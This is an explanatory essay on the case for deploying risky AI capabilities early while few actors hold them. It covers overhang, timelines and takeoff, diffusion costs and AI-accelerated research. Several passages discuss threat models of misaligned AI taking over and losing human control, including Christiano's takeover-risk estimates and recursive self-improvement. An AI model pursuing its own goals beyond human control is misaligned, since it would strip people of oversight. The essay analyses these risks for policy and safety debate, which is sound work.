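# The case for early deployment of risky capabilities while few actors have them

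## What is the argument for going early?

The argument for going early applies when a small group can build something dangerous now and many others will be able to build it later. The group can hold back, or it can go early, which means developing or using the capability sooner than it otherwise would because few others have it yet. People who favour going early think that a few careful actors could use the head start to learn how the capability fails, build defences and settle some rules before everyone else catches up. Most of the current debate is about artificial intelligence, but the builders of the first atomic bombs and the first biologists to splice DNA faced a similar choice.

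A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Training one takes a great deal of compute, the computing power used to train or run a model, so few actors can afford to build one at first. More actors gain the same capabilities as chips improve, methods leak, and companies publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. This spread is called proliferation, and the window is the time between the first actor gaining a capability and many actors having it.

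"Timelines" and "takeoff" describe the pace of AI as a whole. Timelines are how long it will take to develop AI of a given power, often artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems generally smarter than humans. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far more capable. It may be fast or slow, and a slow takeoff would last years or decades, according to the reference entry *AI Takeoff*.

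### The premises

Supporters seldom set the argument out in full. Written as a list, it needs six premises:

1. The capability will arrive anyway, whether or not any particular actor holds back.
2. Fewer actors means less risk, and makes it easier for them to coordinate.
3. Some safety learning needs the real thing. (Safety learning is knowledge of how a capability fails or how people misuse it, and of what prevents this.)
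4. Early holders can set norms that later holders will follow.
5. Waiting may make the later jump larger, because of overhang: unused potential, in hardware or in existing models, that somebody could turn into a sudden jump in capability.
6. These gains outweigh the added risk of having the capability sooner, and the faster proliferation that the first move causes.

The conclusion depends on the last step, which weighs the harm of bringing the danger forward against the benefit of reducing it. Someone could accept that the capability is coming and that people can learn things from real systems that they can't learn from theory, and still think the harm is greater.

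Even if somebody will eventually build a capability, that alone also doesn't justify deploying it early, because the date is still open. In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research foundation, accepted that people cannot prevent superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) but still proposed delaying it to 2040, Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. Supporters of going early have to argue that holding back would produce little delay, or that the delay would do little good.

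### Altman's two-by-two

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made the best-known statement of the argument in *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (Altman, 2023). He wrote that timelines could be short or long and takeoff slow or fast, and that many at OpenAI thought the safest of these four combinations was short timelines with a slow takeoff. Shorter timelines seemed to them "more amenable to coordination" and more likely to lead to a slow takeoff, because less unused compute would have built up by the time AGI arrived. A slow takeoff would leave time to solve the safety problem by experiment and for society to adapt. Altman therefore favored short timelines mostly as a means to a slow takeoff.

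Much of the rest of the essay defends gradual release. Altman argued that a gradual transition to a world with AGI is better than a sudden one, that most expert predictions in the field had been wrong, and that OpenAI's best safety work had come from working with its most capable models. The copy OpenAI publishes also includes the principle of deploying less powerful versions of the technology to minimise "one shot to get it right" situations.

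Although Altman argued for early deployment, he also wanted the leading developers to be able to slow down together at critical junctures, and suggested that they might at some point agree to limit the growth of compute for new models. He said OpenAI would change its plans for continuous deployment if releases began to do more harm than good by empowering malicious actors, disrupting society and the economy, or accelerating an unsafe race. He did not say how to measure any of these harms, so an outsider could not tell when they outweighed the benefits.

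A reader commenting on the essay at the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, questioned the premise about coordination. The reader agreed that short timelines can help coordination, but only if the developer is really trying to coordinate, and thought the release of ChatGPT had shortened timelines while making the race worse. The objection seems logically right, because going early may itself persuade rivals to race, even though a small field makes agreement easier to reach.

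### The fuller reconstruction

Altman gives his reasoning in a few lines. Later in 2023, two writers tried to fill in the rest in *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, a post on LessWrong, a discussion forum where much of the AI safety debate takes place. They hoped Altman would recognise his own view in it. Neither worked at OpenAI or was in touch with its leadership, and neither fully accepted the case. They added the word "continuous" because progress can be slow on average and still come in jumps.

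The first of the reconstruction's four steps is that a slow, continuous takeoff is safer than a fast, discontinuous one. A sudden jump in capabilities could outpace the safety methods and laws that exist at the time. It could also hinder alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, because developers may need each generation of models to help align the next, and a large gap between generations would prevent that. One acknowledged drawback is that a slow takeoff gives more actors time to join in, while the argument assumes that fewer holders means less risk. The reply is that short timelines partly make up for this by keeping the lead with the companies that already have it.

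Next they argue that a slow takeoff is more likely if timelines are short. The case for short timelines depends on this step, because they grant that long timelines followed by an equally slow takeoff would be better still, with the same time during takeoff and more before it. Their evidence was the state of the field in 2023. There were only a handful of frontier labs, all of them Western, and most acknowledged the risks and supported safety work. Training took so much compute that everyone could see who was doing it. Over time new labs would catch up or splinter off, and might be less careful. Compute could also accumulate through better chips, a rush of capital, or a moratorium on large training runs that left the hardware idle. They acknowledge in footnotes that future labs may turn out more cautious if understanding of the risks spreads, and that an intensifying race could undermine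 their reasoning about this compute overhang.

The third step is that time during takeoff is worth more than time before it. During takeoff, researchers could experiment on very powerful systems, regulators could respond to something they had seen, and the public could get used to living with AI. If so, it can be worth giving up some months before takeoff to gain months during it, though how many depends on how much time is gained in return. The paper's most uncomfortable implication is that a leading lab might do well to use up the available overhang, even if that shortens timelines. The paper also suggests that releasing a powerful system can be safer than withholding it, because another developer may release something similar after a lag, and the public would then meet the capability in one larger step.

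This third step has become dated. By 2025 Altman was writing that the world had already crossed the "event horizon", according to *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*, a newsletter's account of his essay "The Gentle Singularity". If takeoff has begun, there is no earlier period left to shorten, and going faster uses up the time that the 2023 argument was meant to save.

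The last step in the argument is that people could survive going early, since even the safest available path may be very dangerous. The authors hope that leading labs would slow down together once a safety test revealed dangerous capabilities. They also hope that AI assistants could do much of the alignment research, because they think checking such research is much easier than producing it. They say they understand this step least well, since it depends mostly on how hard alignment is.

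Under the post, one commenter objected that nobody can choose a slow takeoff, because its speed depends mostly on the technology. A reply agreed and added that companies probably have more direct control over timelines. This is a problem for the argument, because shortening timelines is the harmful part of going early, while the benefit depends on how timelines affect takeoff speed, which a company can't observe or control.

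Another commenter defended acceleration with a calculation over two equally likely worlds. In the first, takeoff can be fast and alignment is hard, and humanity has a 1 percent chance of surviving if companies hold back and no chance if they accelerate. In the second, overhang matters a lot and alignment is merely tricky, and accelerating raises the chance from 5 to 50 percent. On average, humanity's chance of survival is 25 percent if companies accelerate and 3 percent if they hold back. These figures are guesses, and the result depends almost entirely on the jump from 5 to 50 percent, so a reader who doubts that acceleration could help that much has no reason to accept the conclusion.

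The authors close with the cruxes, the points on which they expect disagreement to turn:

- how hard alignment is
- whether anyone can slow AI development without increasing the compute overhang
- how likely unavoidable jumps in capability or compute supply are
- how cautious current labs are compared with future ones
- whether the overhang will grow or shrink with time
- how feasible coordination is, and whether a demonstration of dangerous capability would bring it about

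The argument should also account for how much the first actor's move speeds up everyone else. If going early to use the window also shortens it, the actor may end up with less time than before.

### The Collingridge dilemma

The AI argument builds on an older problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, which the British scholar David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, society can still control it, but nobody knows enough about its harms to say what control it needs. Collingridge wrote, "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen", in a sentence Evgeny Morozov quoted for Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012). Later the harms are plain, but control has become slow and expensive. This is partly for political reasons. Edward Parson explains in *Social Control of Technological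 Risks* that once a technology is widely used, people and groups come to have an interest in keeping it.

The argument for going early is that if a few actors build the dangerous capability while the field is small, they gain knowledge that normally comes late while control is still easy. Parson's survey of past cases gives this some support. In risky scientific research, knowledge of the hazards was very poor but control was strong, because funders could impose conditions and the researchers formed a small, tightly connected community that could argue the matter out. No catastrophe followed in the cases where the research went ahead, but Parson cautions that the researchers may simply have been lucky.

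This escape is incomplete, though, because for many technologies the missing knowledge is about what millions of people will do with them, which a small group cannot find out. Parson counts smartphones among these, and puts AI in a related class of loosely defined technologies whose risks depend heavily on their use. A developer can learn from early work whether a model deceives its testers, but much less about what happens to schools or elections once everyone has the model. Wide use would supply that answer, but it also creates constituencies that resist control. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) raises the same problem for AI in high-stakes sectors, where people may recognise the bad consequences only after significant harm.

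Collingridge did not think the dilemma was hopeless, but he proposed different remedies. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, list several of them: keep several options open, prefer choices whose errors are quick and easy to correct, and avoid decisions that can't be made in small steps. Altman's preference for releasing weaker systems first fits this advice fairly well. A race to build enormous training clusters goes against it, because Collingridge saw high capital costs and dependence on specialised infrastructure as signs of an inflexible technology, and thought that competition narrows the options people will consider.

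### Four acts under one word

Writers on this subject often use "deployment" to mean everything that follows the decision to go ahead. That includes at least four acts, which differ in who gets the capability and what anyone can learn from each.

| Act | Who can use the capability | What it can yield |
|---|---|---|
| Developing in secret | The developer | Proof that the thing works, and a lead |
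| Testing in containment | The developer and invited examiners, in a closed environment | Knowledge of how the system itself fails |
| Restricted release | Chosen users, such as vetted security teams | Defences, and experience of real work |
| General release | The public | Knowledge of mass use and misuse, and wider adaptation |

An argument for one of these options does not by itself support the next. If safety research requires studying the actual capability, that justifies developing it in containment, and perhaps a restricted release where the lesson depends on real users. Setting norms requires some openness, so secret development does little to help, because nobody can follow an example they have never heard of. Only general release lets the whole public adapt, but it also gives the capability to the people proponents worry about, and the developer cannot withdraw the capability if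 the weights are open.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gives a recent version of the argument that separates development from deployment. For many scenarios, he recommends reaching AGI quickly and then pausing before rolling it out, which he describes as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He expects a "safety windfall" once researchers have the actual system, because they can test it under controlled conditions and use its abilities to speed up their work. Safety progress would be very rapid for some weeks or months and fast for about a year, with diminishing returns after that. In some of his scenarios, it is better to develop AGI faster so that these gains come sooner. However, his model assumes the windfall and counts only the interests of people alive today, who stand to gain greatly from the medicine that superintelligence might bring. The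 mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full Speed Ahead*, classes the paper as accelerationism, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances.

Even on Bostrom's assumptions, the case for hurrying depends on a pause before deployment. He notes that safety tests are worth little unless the people in charge are willing and able to let the results change their decision to deploy. A company that cites the windfall to justify building fast, but then releases on its usual schedule, follows only the risky part of his advice.

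Altman's essay sometimes fails to distinguish between kinds of release. It calls for more use of AI in the world by "putting models in our API, open-sourcing them, etc.", although a company can cut off customers who reach a model through its API, an online access service, but cannot recall an open-weight model. Altman did draw this distinction in a footnote, where he wrote that OpenAI had once thought it should release everything but had since decided that this was wrong and that it needed to work out how to share access safely.

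## Does holding back now cause a sudden jump later?

The fifth premise of the argument for early deployment is that waiting may make the later jump larger because of overhang. Writers use "overhang" for at least three kinds of unused potential, and a pause affects each differently.

### Hardware, latent abilities and adoption

In 2023, Altman worried about a hardware overhang, a build-up of unused compute. During a pause, chips keep improving and factories keep making them, so the first training run afterwards can be much larger than the last one before it.

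Latent abilities are things a model can already do if somebody finds the right way to draw them out. The usual example is chain-of-thought prompting, which means asking a model to write out its intermediate steps before it answers. This raised scores on reasoning problems without any change to the model. A ban on training would do little to stop discoveries like this, because anyone with access to a model can look for them.

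More recently, people have also used "capability overhang" to mean the gap between what models can do and what people use them for. A law firm that pays for a capable model but still drafts every contract by hand is part of this adoption gap. A company can narrow it by selling its existing models more widely and teaching customers to use them, so the gap is no reason to build a more dangerous model.

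The adoption gap can still affect the pace of research, because investors respond to what they see. Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment research at OpenAI, thinks ChatGPT had a large effect because most people had underrated what language models could already do. He expected the gap to close soon anyway, probably when GPT-4 came out a few months later. In 2023 he guessed that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed powerful AI by one to four weeks. A critic estimated eight to sixteen weeks, and worried more that the release had drawn Microsoft and Google into a race.

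### A five-year pause in numbers

Most arguments against a pause concern hardware. *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, a 2023 AI Impacts survey by Jeffrey Heninger, describes a hypothetical five-year worldwide ban on all progress in AI capabilities, which then ends completely. Chips keep improving during the ban.

If the compute a dollar buys grows by 32 percent a year, it doubles every two and a half years and roughly quadruples over a five-year ban. A company that spent $100 million on its last training run before the ban could buy about four times as much compute for the same money on the day the ban ends.

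Ordinary progress would produce a fourfold gain in about ten months, if each year companies also double their training budgets and better algorithms double what a given amount of compute can achieve. The three gains multiply to about 5.3 times a year. This ban would therefore delay AI by five years and then release ten months of progress at once.

The jump is much larger if money and ideas pile up too:

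| What keeps growing during the ban | Gain available when it ends | Same gain in ordinary progress |
|---|---|---|
| Compute per dollar | 4 times | 10 months |
| Compute per dollar and training budgets | 128 times | Nearly 3 years |
| Compute per dollar, budgets and algorithms | About 4,100 times | 5 years |

These growth rates are illustrative, but the pattern holds for any similar set. A ban leaves a modest overhang if it stops research and investment, but could leave an enormous one if it stops only the large training runs while researchers keep publishing and investors keep saving.

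Even in the last row, no level of AI arrives sooner than it would have without the ban. The drawback is that society spends five years with the old systems and then gets five years of progress in one step, with little chance to study the stages in between. In practice, that step would take months, since companies would need to build data centres and train the new models.

### What happened to other technologies

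Heninger searched several hundred graphs for other technologies that had jumped ahead like this. The graphs came from a database of 135 cost and production histories and from 21 case studies of technological progress. He looked for a steady trend, then a pause with an outside cause such as a war or a law, then rapid growth back to the trend because the technology's main input had kept improving. He concluded that he knew of no good examples.

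The land speed record came closest to a sudden jump after a pause. Progress stopped in 1939, when the Second World War turned industry to other work, and apart from a record in 1947 it did not resume until 1963. Engines improved a great deal during the pause. Armed forces had the first jet engines, and private buyers could not easily get one until after the Boeing 707 entered service in 1958. In 1963 a jet-powered car took the record for the first time, and two years of very fast progress followed. The record still fell a little short of the pre-war trend and then stalled again. Heninger adds that these cars had no economic or military importance and cost tens of millions of dollars at most. If more had been at stake, someone might have fitted a jet engine sooner, and progress would have been smoother.

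Other apparent matches had different causes. Progress in optical cables clearly paused and then returned to trend, but the delay was technical. One generation of cable needed three design changes to work together, while most had needed only one. Prohibition in the United States is a rare case of a ban that lawmakers later reversed. Americans drank less after it than before, which doesn't suggest that thirteen years of industrial progress had suddenly made alcohol cheap, though Heninger could not find comparable prices.

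He suggests several reasons why overhangs are rare. Temporary bans tend to become permanent, or to leave stricter rules behind, because the coalition that won the ban still exists when the ban is due to expire. A ban also reduces hype, so investors take their money elsewhere and students choose other careers, and talent is slow to return. And if the banned technology accounted for much of the demand for its input, the input improves more slowly.

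Few people expect an overhang in other technologies, as nuclear power illustrates. Reactors were getting steadily cheaper in the 1960s until tighter safety rules reversed the trend. Advocates of looser rules hope to make reactors about ten times cheaper, which would return costs to 1960s levels. Heninger estimates that extending the old trend to the present, as the overhang argument does for AI, would mean predicting reactors a million times cheaper.

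A reader of the survey proposed another case, the naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s. These limited warship building for years, and the United States then built aircraft carriers very quickly during the Second World War. Heninger found something like an overhang for the US navy and perhaps the Italian one, but for no other great power. He thought the data were too poor to trust. The war is also enough to explain why the United States built so many ships.

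The survey is good evidence that a pause does not normally lead to a jump. It is weaker evidence about pauses in which outsiders stop an important technology, its main input keeps improving, and the restriction is then lifted completely, because few pauses have met all these conditions. AI Impacts considers hardware overhang plausible and bad, but expects AI progress to resume at a similar or slower rate after a ban, if the ban ends at all.

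### Do cheaper chips make AI different?

Critics of the comparison reply that computing power keeps getting cheaper and is useful for almost any new AI design. Researchers have often beaten earlier results soon after better hardware arrived, by trying algorithms that had not been practical before. Cheaper chips should therefore lead to better models more reliably than cheaper jet engines lead to faster cars.

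Heninger argues that jet engines kept improving without record-breaking cars because those cars were a negligible part of the market. AI developers are a large part of the market for the chips they use, so a ban would leave chipmakers with less money and less reason to improve their chips. If the yearly improvement fell from 32 to 16 percent, the fourfold gain in the example above would shrink to about twofold.

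This answer works better for some bans than for others. Companies barred from training larger models could still sell their existing ones, and they would keep buying chips to run them. When the ban ended, they could use those chips for training. A cap on training runs might therefore leave most of the hardware overhang in place. A ban that wrecked the AI business would remove much of it but would be far harder to pass.

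The effect of a hardware cap also depends on whether algorithms would keep improving without more compute. If they would, the cap would not reduce the largest part of the jump in the table. But researchers may need ever larger experiments to find better algorithms, in which case the cap would slow algorithmic progress too.

In July 2026 Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined part of this problem by estimating how much coding agents speed up researchers at the AI company Anthropic. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding, and agents now let them produce eight times as much code. Under a standard formula in economics (Cobb-Douglas, in which more of one input can partly make up for less of another), their output rises by the square root of 8, or about 2.8 times. If more code can't make up for less of their other work, output can at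 most double. Kwa says these assumptions are his own and that others at METR disagree with them.

Research speed depends on compute as well as labour, so these figures overstate the effect on progress. If labour and compute count equally in the same kind of formula, researchers who get 2.8 times as much done speed up research by only about 1.7 times when their compute stays fixed. If compute is a strict bottleneck, they don't speed it up at all, and algorithms improve only as fast as the existing chips allow. Whether a cap on hardware would hold back ideas therefore depends on which formula is right, and Kwa's figures can't settle that because he measured code rather than discoveries.

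### Christiano's trade

Christiano made the most careful case for an overhang effect in 2023, in a debate over reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). He had helped invent this method, which trains models on people's ratings of their answers. Some safety researchers thought the work had done harm by making language models more useful and so speeding up the field. Christiano replied that faster progress now tends to mean slower progress later, and he gave numerical estimates of this tradeoff.

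He thought it very plausible that making AI look one year more advanced today would bring powerful AI forward by about half a year. The effect is less than a full year because AI also depends on companies gradually raising their spending, chips improving, people training for the field, and firms building products, all of which take time. Better AI speeds these up, but by less than a year. The world therefore loses one year now and gets half a year back later, when AI is closer to being dangerous. The trade breaks even if a year in that later period is worth two years now.

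The same calculation works for other estimates. If a year of extra progress brings powerful AI forward by *s* years, then 1 − *s* years are regained later, and the trade breaks even when a later year is worth 1/(1 − *s*) years now. This break-even value is 2 for *s* = 0.5, 4 for *s* = 0.75, and 10 for *s* = 0.9. If *s* reaches 1, no time is regained, and no value placed on later time can justify the acceleration.

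Christiano did think later time was worth significantly more than earlier time, for much the same reasons as the two writers who reconstructed Altman's case. He thought most of the safety community's work at the time was at least ten times less valuable than work done close to a catastrophe, though he thought the average difference was smaller. Acceleration could be worthwhile under those estimates, but he did not conclude that it was.

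He thought that speeding up AI progress had probably gone from net beneficial to net harmful around GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020. If someone had built GPT-3 in 2010, he thought, AI might have reached its 2023 level by about 2018. Progress from there would have been slower, since researchers would already have made the easy gains, and people would have had longer to respond to the risk. By 2023 he thought faster progress was probably harmful, though less harmful than it seems if one ignores the later slowdown.

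He also said that hindsight might reverse this. Perhaps really good safety work could not begin until researchers had systems that showed the real problems, in which case a year in 2023 was worth very little and speeding through it did some good. But he added that progress in 2023 could be significantly harmful if catastrophically risky AI was very close.

### Conjecture's reply

Conjecture, an AI safety company, answered Christiano in *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023). Christiano had written that avoiding RLHF would make people underestimate AI for longer, "slowing progress now but leading to faster and more abrupt change later". The post also quotes Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who similarly worried that slowing down would let overhangs in compute and algorithms grow, making it easier for a misaligned AI, one whose goals conflict with people's, to take over.

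Conjecture objected that closing an overhang always advances capabilities, because drawing out a model's latent abilities means discovering new capabilities that developers then build on. It cited chain-of-thought prompting, which a small group of people who played the text game AI Dungeon had known about for years before the wider field noticed. Conjecture argued that the years of obscurity had slowed the field down, since labs trained models to use the method once it was public and capabilities rose significantly.

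Readers disputed this history in the comments. One replied that the method became popular when models were good enough to benefit from it, around the time of Google's PaLM model, and that the earlier delay had almost no effect on timelines. If this is right, some abilities stay latent only because today's models can't yet make much use of them, and searching for them early would gain little.

Conjecture's other main argument was that gains compound. A graph in the post shows AI capabilities rising exponentially, with a second curve that starts slightly ahead and reaches the level of a lethal AI much sooner. Conjecture concluded that small accelerations now can bring catastrophe significantly closer, and that if every alignment researcher excuses their own contribution as small, the contributions soon add up.

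The commenters pointed out that exponential growth does not behave this way. Suppose capability doubles every year and somebody adds a one-off gain of 10 percent. The gap between the two curves keeps widening, but every later milestone arrives earlier by the same amount, about 50 days. A gain equal to a year of progress brings every later milestone forward by one year. One commenter noted that the supposedly small push in Conjecture's graph equaled all the progress the whole field would make in a third to a half of the time remaining.

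This answers the claim that tiny gains turn into huge losses of time, but it doesn't support Christiano's estimate that *s* is one half. In a pure exponential, each year gained is a year lost, so *s* equals 1. His estimate depends on slower processes, such as investment and chip production, that advances in AI cannot fully speed up.

Small early gains shorten the time until dangerous AI by more if growth is faster than exponential, as one commenter suggested it might be. In the simplest such model, where the rate of progress rises with the square of capability, a one-off gain of 10 percent removes about 9 percent of the remaining time. That is eleven months if dangerous AI is ten years away, and about one month if it is a year away. Conjecture's warning is stronger in this case, particularly for work done long before AI becomes dangerous.

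Another commenter argued that closing an overhang early is clearly good only under two conditions. First, it must be almost certain that someone would close it eventually. Second, closing it early must not change what happens afterwards: investors don't spend more because of an impressive demonstration, researchers don't get new ideas from using the better system, and the overhang is not the last obstacle to AGI. The commenter's example was an imaginary button that delivers half of all remaining progress at once, then stops research until the date when that progress would otherwise have been made. Real developers keep working after they have used up the overhang.

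### Thresholds

Christiano and his critics mostly argued about how much time an acceleration takes away. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares doubt that using up the hardware would make progress gradual at all. They explain why in *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

They think intelligence probably has thresholds, beyond which a small improvement has very large effects. The change from chimpanzee-level to human intelligence was gradual from one generation to the next, but it was fast by evolutionary standards, and other animals had no time to adapt. Even if developers use every available chip, so that the smartest AI takes up a large share of the world's compute, that AI might still find better algorithms and chip designs that soon allow a thousand smarter and faster successors.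 There is a lot of room for such gains, since a data centre draws as much electricity as a small city while a human body runs on about 100 watts.

Yudkowsky and Soares add that a large training run creates its own overhang. When it ends, the developer has a finished model and can use the training hardware to run many copies of it. As a rough rule, running a model takes a third as much computation per token (a word or part of a word) as training it. A cluster that spent three months training a model on 15 trillion tokens could in theory process 45 trillion in the next three months. Real systems generate text less efficiently, but they could still do the work of a very large number of people.

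A training run that uses every chip frees them all when it finishes, which weakens the idea that a developer can use up the overhang by building as early as possible. Building early might still help somewhat, because there would be fewer chips in total to run copies of the model. The case for thresholds rests on analogies with evolution and industrial history. These show that a gradual process can be too fast for bystanders, but they don't show where AI would speed up.

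Their last objection is that developers would not learn what they need from training more AI models as early as possible. Developers grow models through training rather than designing them piece by piece, and according to Yudkowsky and Soares, nobody is close to knowing how to grow one that reliably cares about what its makers intend. The later years in Christiano's argument are valuable only if researchers can use them to develop working safety methods, so a reader who agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares on this should value those years much less.

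### When AI speeds up AI research

Christiano's half-year came from the slow processes around AI research. He was writing in 2023, when people did nearly all of that research. If AI does much of the work, better models speed up research on the next ones, and less of the lost time is recovered.

METR studied the pace of AI development at Anthropic between August and October 2026. Its staff spent eleven weeks on internal data about models, training compute and staffing, and interviewed about fifteen employees. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks roughly twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and tentatively guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building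 AI*).

The size of the effect is uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports a central estimate that progress was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. This estimate is based on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowered the figure to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than those of its rivals.

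Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic did this to avoid helping other developers go faster. The measurements cover tasks with clear right answers, and progress on messier work may be slower.

Even the lower figures matter for the trade. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI without human help, less than a year away. The trend began only in late 2025, so extending it is a weak basis for a date. But if the feedback is real, *s* in Christiano's sum moves towards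 1, and a later year has to be worth four or ten times as much as a year now, instead of only twice as much.

The time regained later is also less useful than it looks. When progress runs at twice the old speed, AI changes as much in half a year as it used to in a full year. Safety researchers then get less time with each generation of models, unless AI helps them as much as it helps the people building the next generation. Outside evaluators may not keep up either. Anthropic has an early-warning threshold for automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed that threshold, though it agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models was low.

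Automated research also makes a hardware overhang more dangerous. In 2023, a company with spare chips after a pause could use them for a larger training run. By late 2026, it could also use them to run more copies of its models as AI researchers. A pause that let chips pile up might therefore end in a faster catch-up than the fourfold example suggests. So the METR finding weakens the case for speeding up, but it also makes a badly designed pause more dangerous.

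Christiano has since become much more worried. He had long believed that takeoff would be fairly gradual, but in September 2026 he warned of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026). By November he had joined the OpenAI Foundation's board and was giving a series of public lectures in Toronto. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he opened the series by saying there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He meant that AI systems would pursue their own goals and that people would be as powerless to stop them as an ordinary citizen is to stop the US military.

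In an interview with Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, he put the risk of takeover in the next year closer to 10 percent than to 1 percent, and significantly above 10 percent if developers took no precautions that slowed them down. He thought there was about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year on the current path. These are one expert's judgements, but they matter for his earlier argument because he had said in 2023 that acceleration could be significantly harmful if catastrophic AI was very close.

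Christiano proposes that labs stop improving their algorithms until they can secure their models and research secrets against theft. "I think they should stop that right now," he said (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). Developers could still use new chips during such a pause, so less hardware would sit idle than under a ban on training. But undiscovered improvements would pile up, and Christiano had argued in 2023 that people find the obvious ones quickly once they look.

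Christiano wants the pause anyway, because he doubts that labs could slow down later. He told Patel that if a company built very powerful AI and held it back for safety reasons, there would be a good chance that the system or the techniques behind it would leak or be stolen. The 2023 case for a short timeline and a slow takeoff relied on leading labs being able to slow down together once they saw danger. Christiano now expects that to be hardest when it matters most.

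## How long does the field stay small, and can export controls keep it small?

Christiano worries that powerful models, or the techniques behind them, will leak. Even if nothing leaks, a capability that only a few companies can afford today will become affordable to many more. Early deployment helps only while the field is small, and how long it stays small depends mostly on how fast training gets cheaper. Governments can also try to prolong this period by keeping advanced chips away from rivals.

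### How a capability becomes affordable

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of getting more performance per dollar spent on training compute. Better chips do more computation per dollar, and better algorithms need less computation to reach the same performance. As both improve, more actors can afford a given level of performance (the access effect), and a given budget buys more performance (the performance effect). The performance effect helps the biggest spenders as much as anyone.

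Performance is *p* = *a*(*h*(*i*)), where *i* is the money invested, *h* converts money into computation and *a* converts computation into performance. Both *h* and *a* improve over time, so the investment needed for a given performance falls (the access effect) and the performance from a given investment rises (the performance effect).

The cost of training an AI model to a given level of performance has fallen quickly. Computation per dollar on AI chips doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021. In image recognition, better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given accuracy every nine months between 2012 and 2022. Together, these rates halve the cost about every six and a half months. Actual prices fell at a similar speed. Training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020,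 and two years later Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price.

Suppose, then, that the first developer of some dangerous capability spends $1 billion on training, and that the cost halves every six months.

| Time since the first model | Cost of matching it | What $1 billion buys, at the original prices |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| 1 year | $250 million | $4 billion |
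| 2 years | $63 million | $16 billion |
| 3 years | $16 million | $64 billion |
| 5 years | $1 million | About $1 trillion |

A company with $100 million can match the first model after about 20 months, and a group with $1 million can match it after five years. In general, the wait is the halving time multiplied by the number of times the leader's budget must halve to equal the follower's. If neither budget changes, the company with $100 million stays 20 months behind the leader but eventually gains each capability the leader had first. Dangerous capabilities should therefore appear first among the few developers with the most compute, and then spread.

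Pilz and colleagues mention several complications. The leaders have raised their spending faster than everyone else and keep some of their best algorithms secret, which widens the gap. On some tasks, improvements beyond a certain level are worth little. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99 percent accuracy since the early 2000s, so a richer developer gains almost nothing by doing it better. And if a leader publishes its model's weights, nobody else has to pay to train it.

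In the same example, a developer willing to spend $4 billion could build the model a year sooner. If a group with $10 million still gets there on its original date, the window grows from 40 months to 52. But the early model may also help others catch up, by giving them methods to copy or by attracting investors to the field. If they also get there a year sooner, the window is still 40 months and everyone faces the danger a year earlier.

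### The gaps in 2026

Estimates of the gap between developers depend a good deal on who measures it and how. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measures the time between a publicly available closed model (one whose weights the developer keeps private) first reaching a score and the public release of the weights of an open-weight model with the same score. The scores come from an index that puts models from different years on one scale. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, averages the lag over time on its own index of many benchmarks. A third analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, uses 17 benchmarks and separates those with public questions from those with private ones.

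Comparisons between countries are less formal. Axios' *AI+ Government* reported in May 2026 on a Commerce Department analysis of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese model. The writer Dan Wang gave a general estimate in November in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave figures for both Chinese and American rivals in an essay the same month. StanislavKrym (2026) quotes the essay in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*.

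| Who is behind whom | Gap | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Best open-weight model, behind public closed models | 93 days on December 3, 2026 | Raschka |
| Best American open-weight model, behind public closed models | 177 days on December 3, 2026 | Raschka |
| Best open-weight models, behind closed models | 4 months on average since January 2026 | Epoch AI |
| Open models, behind closed models, on public benchmarks | 4–6 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
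| Open models, behind closed models, on private benchmarks | 8–10 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, behind the American frontier | About 8 months | Commerce Department, in Axios |
| Chinese labs, behind American ones | 6–9 months | Wang, in Freedom Frequency |
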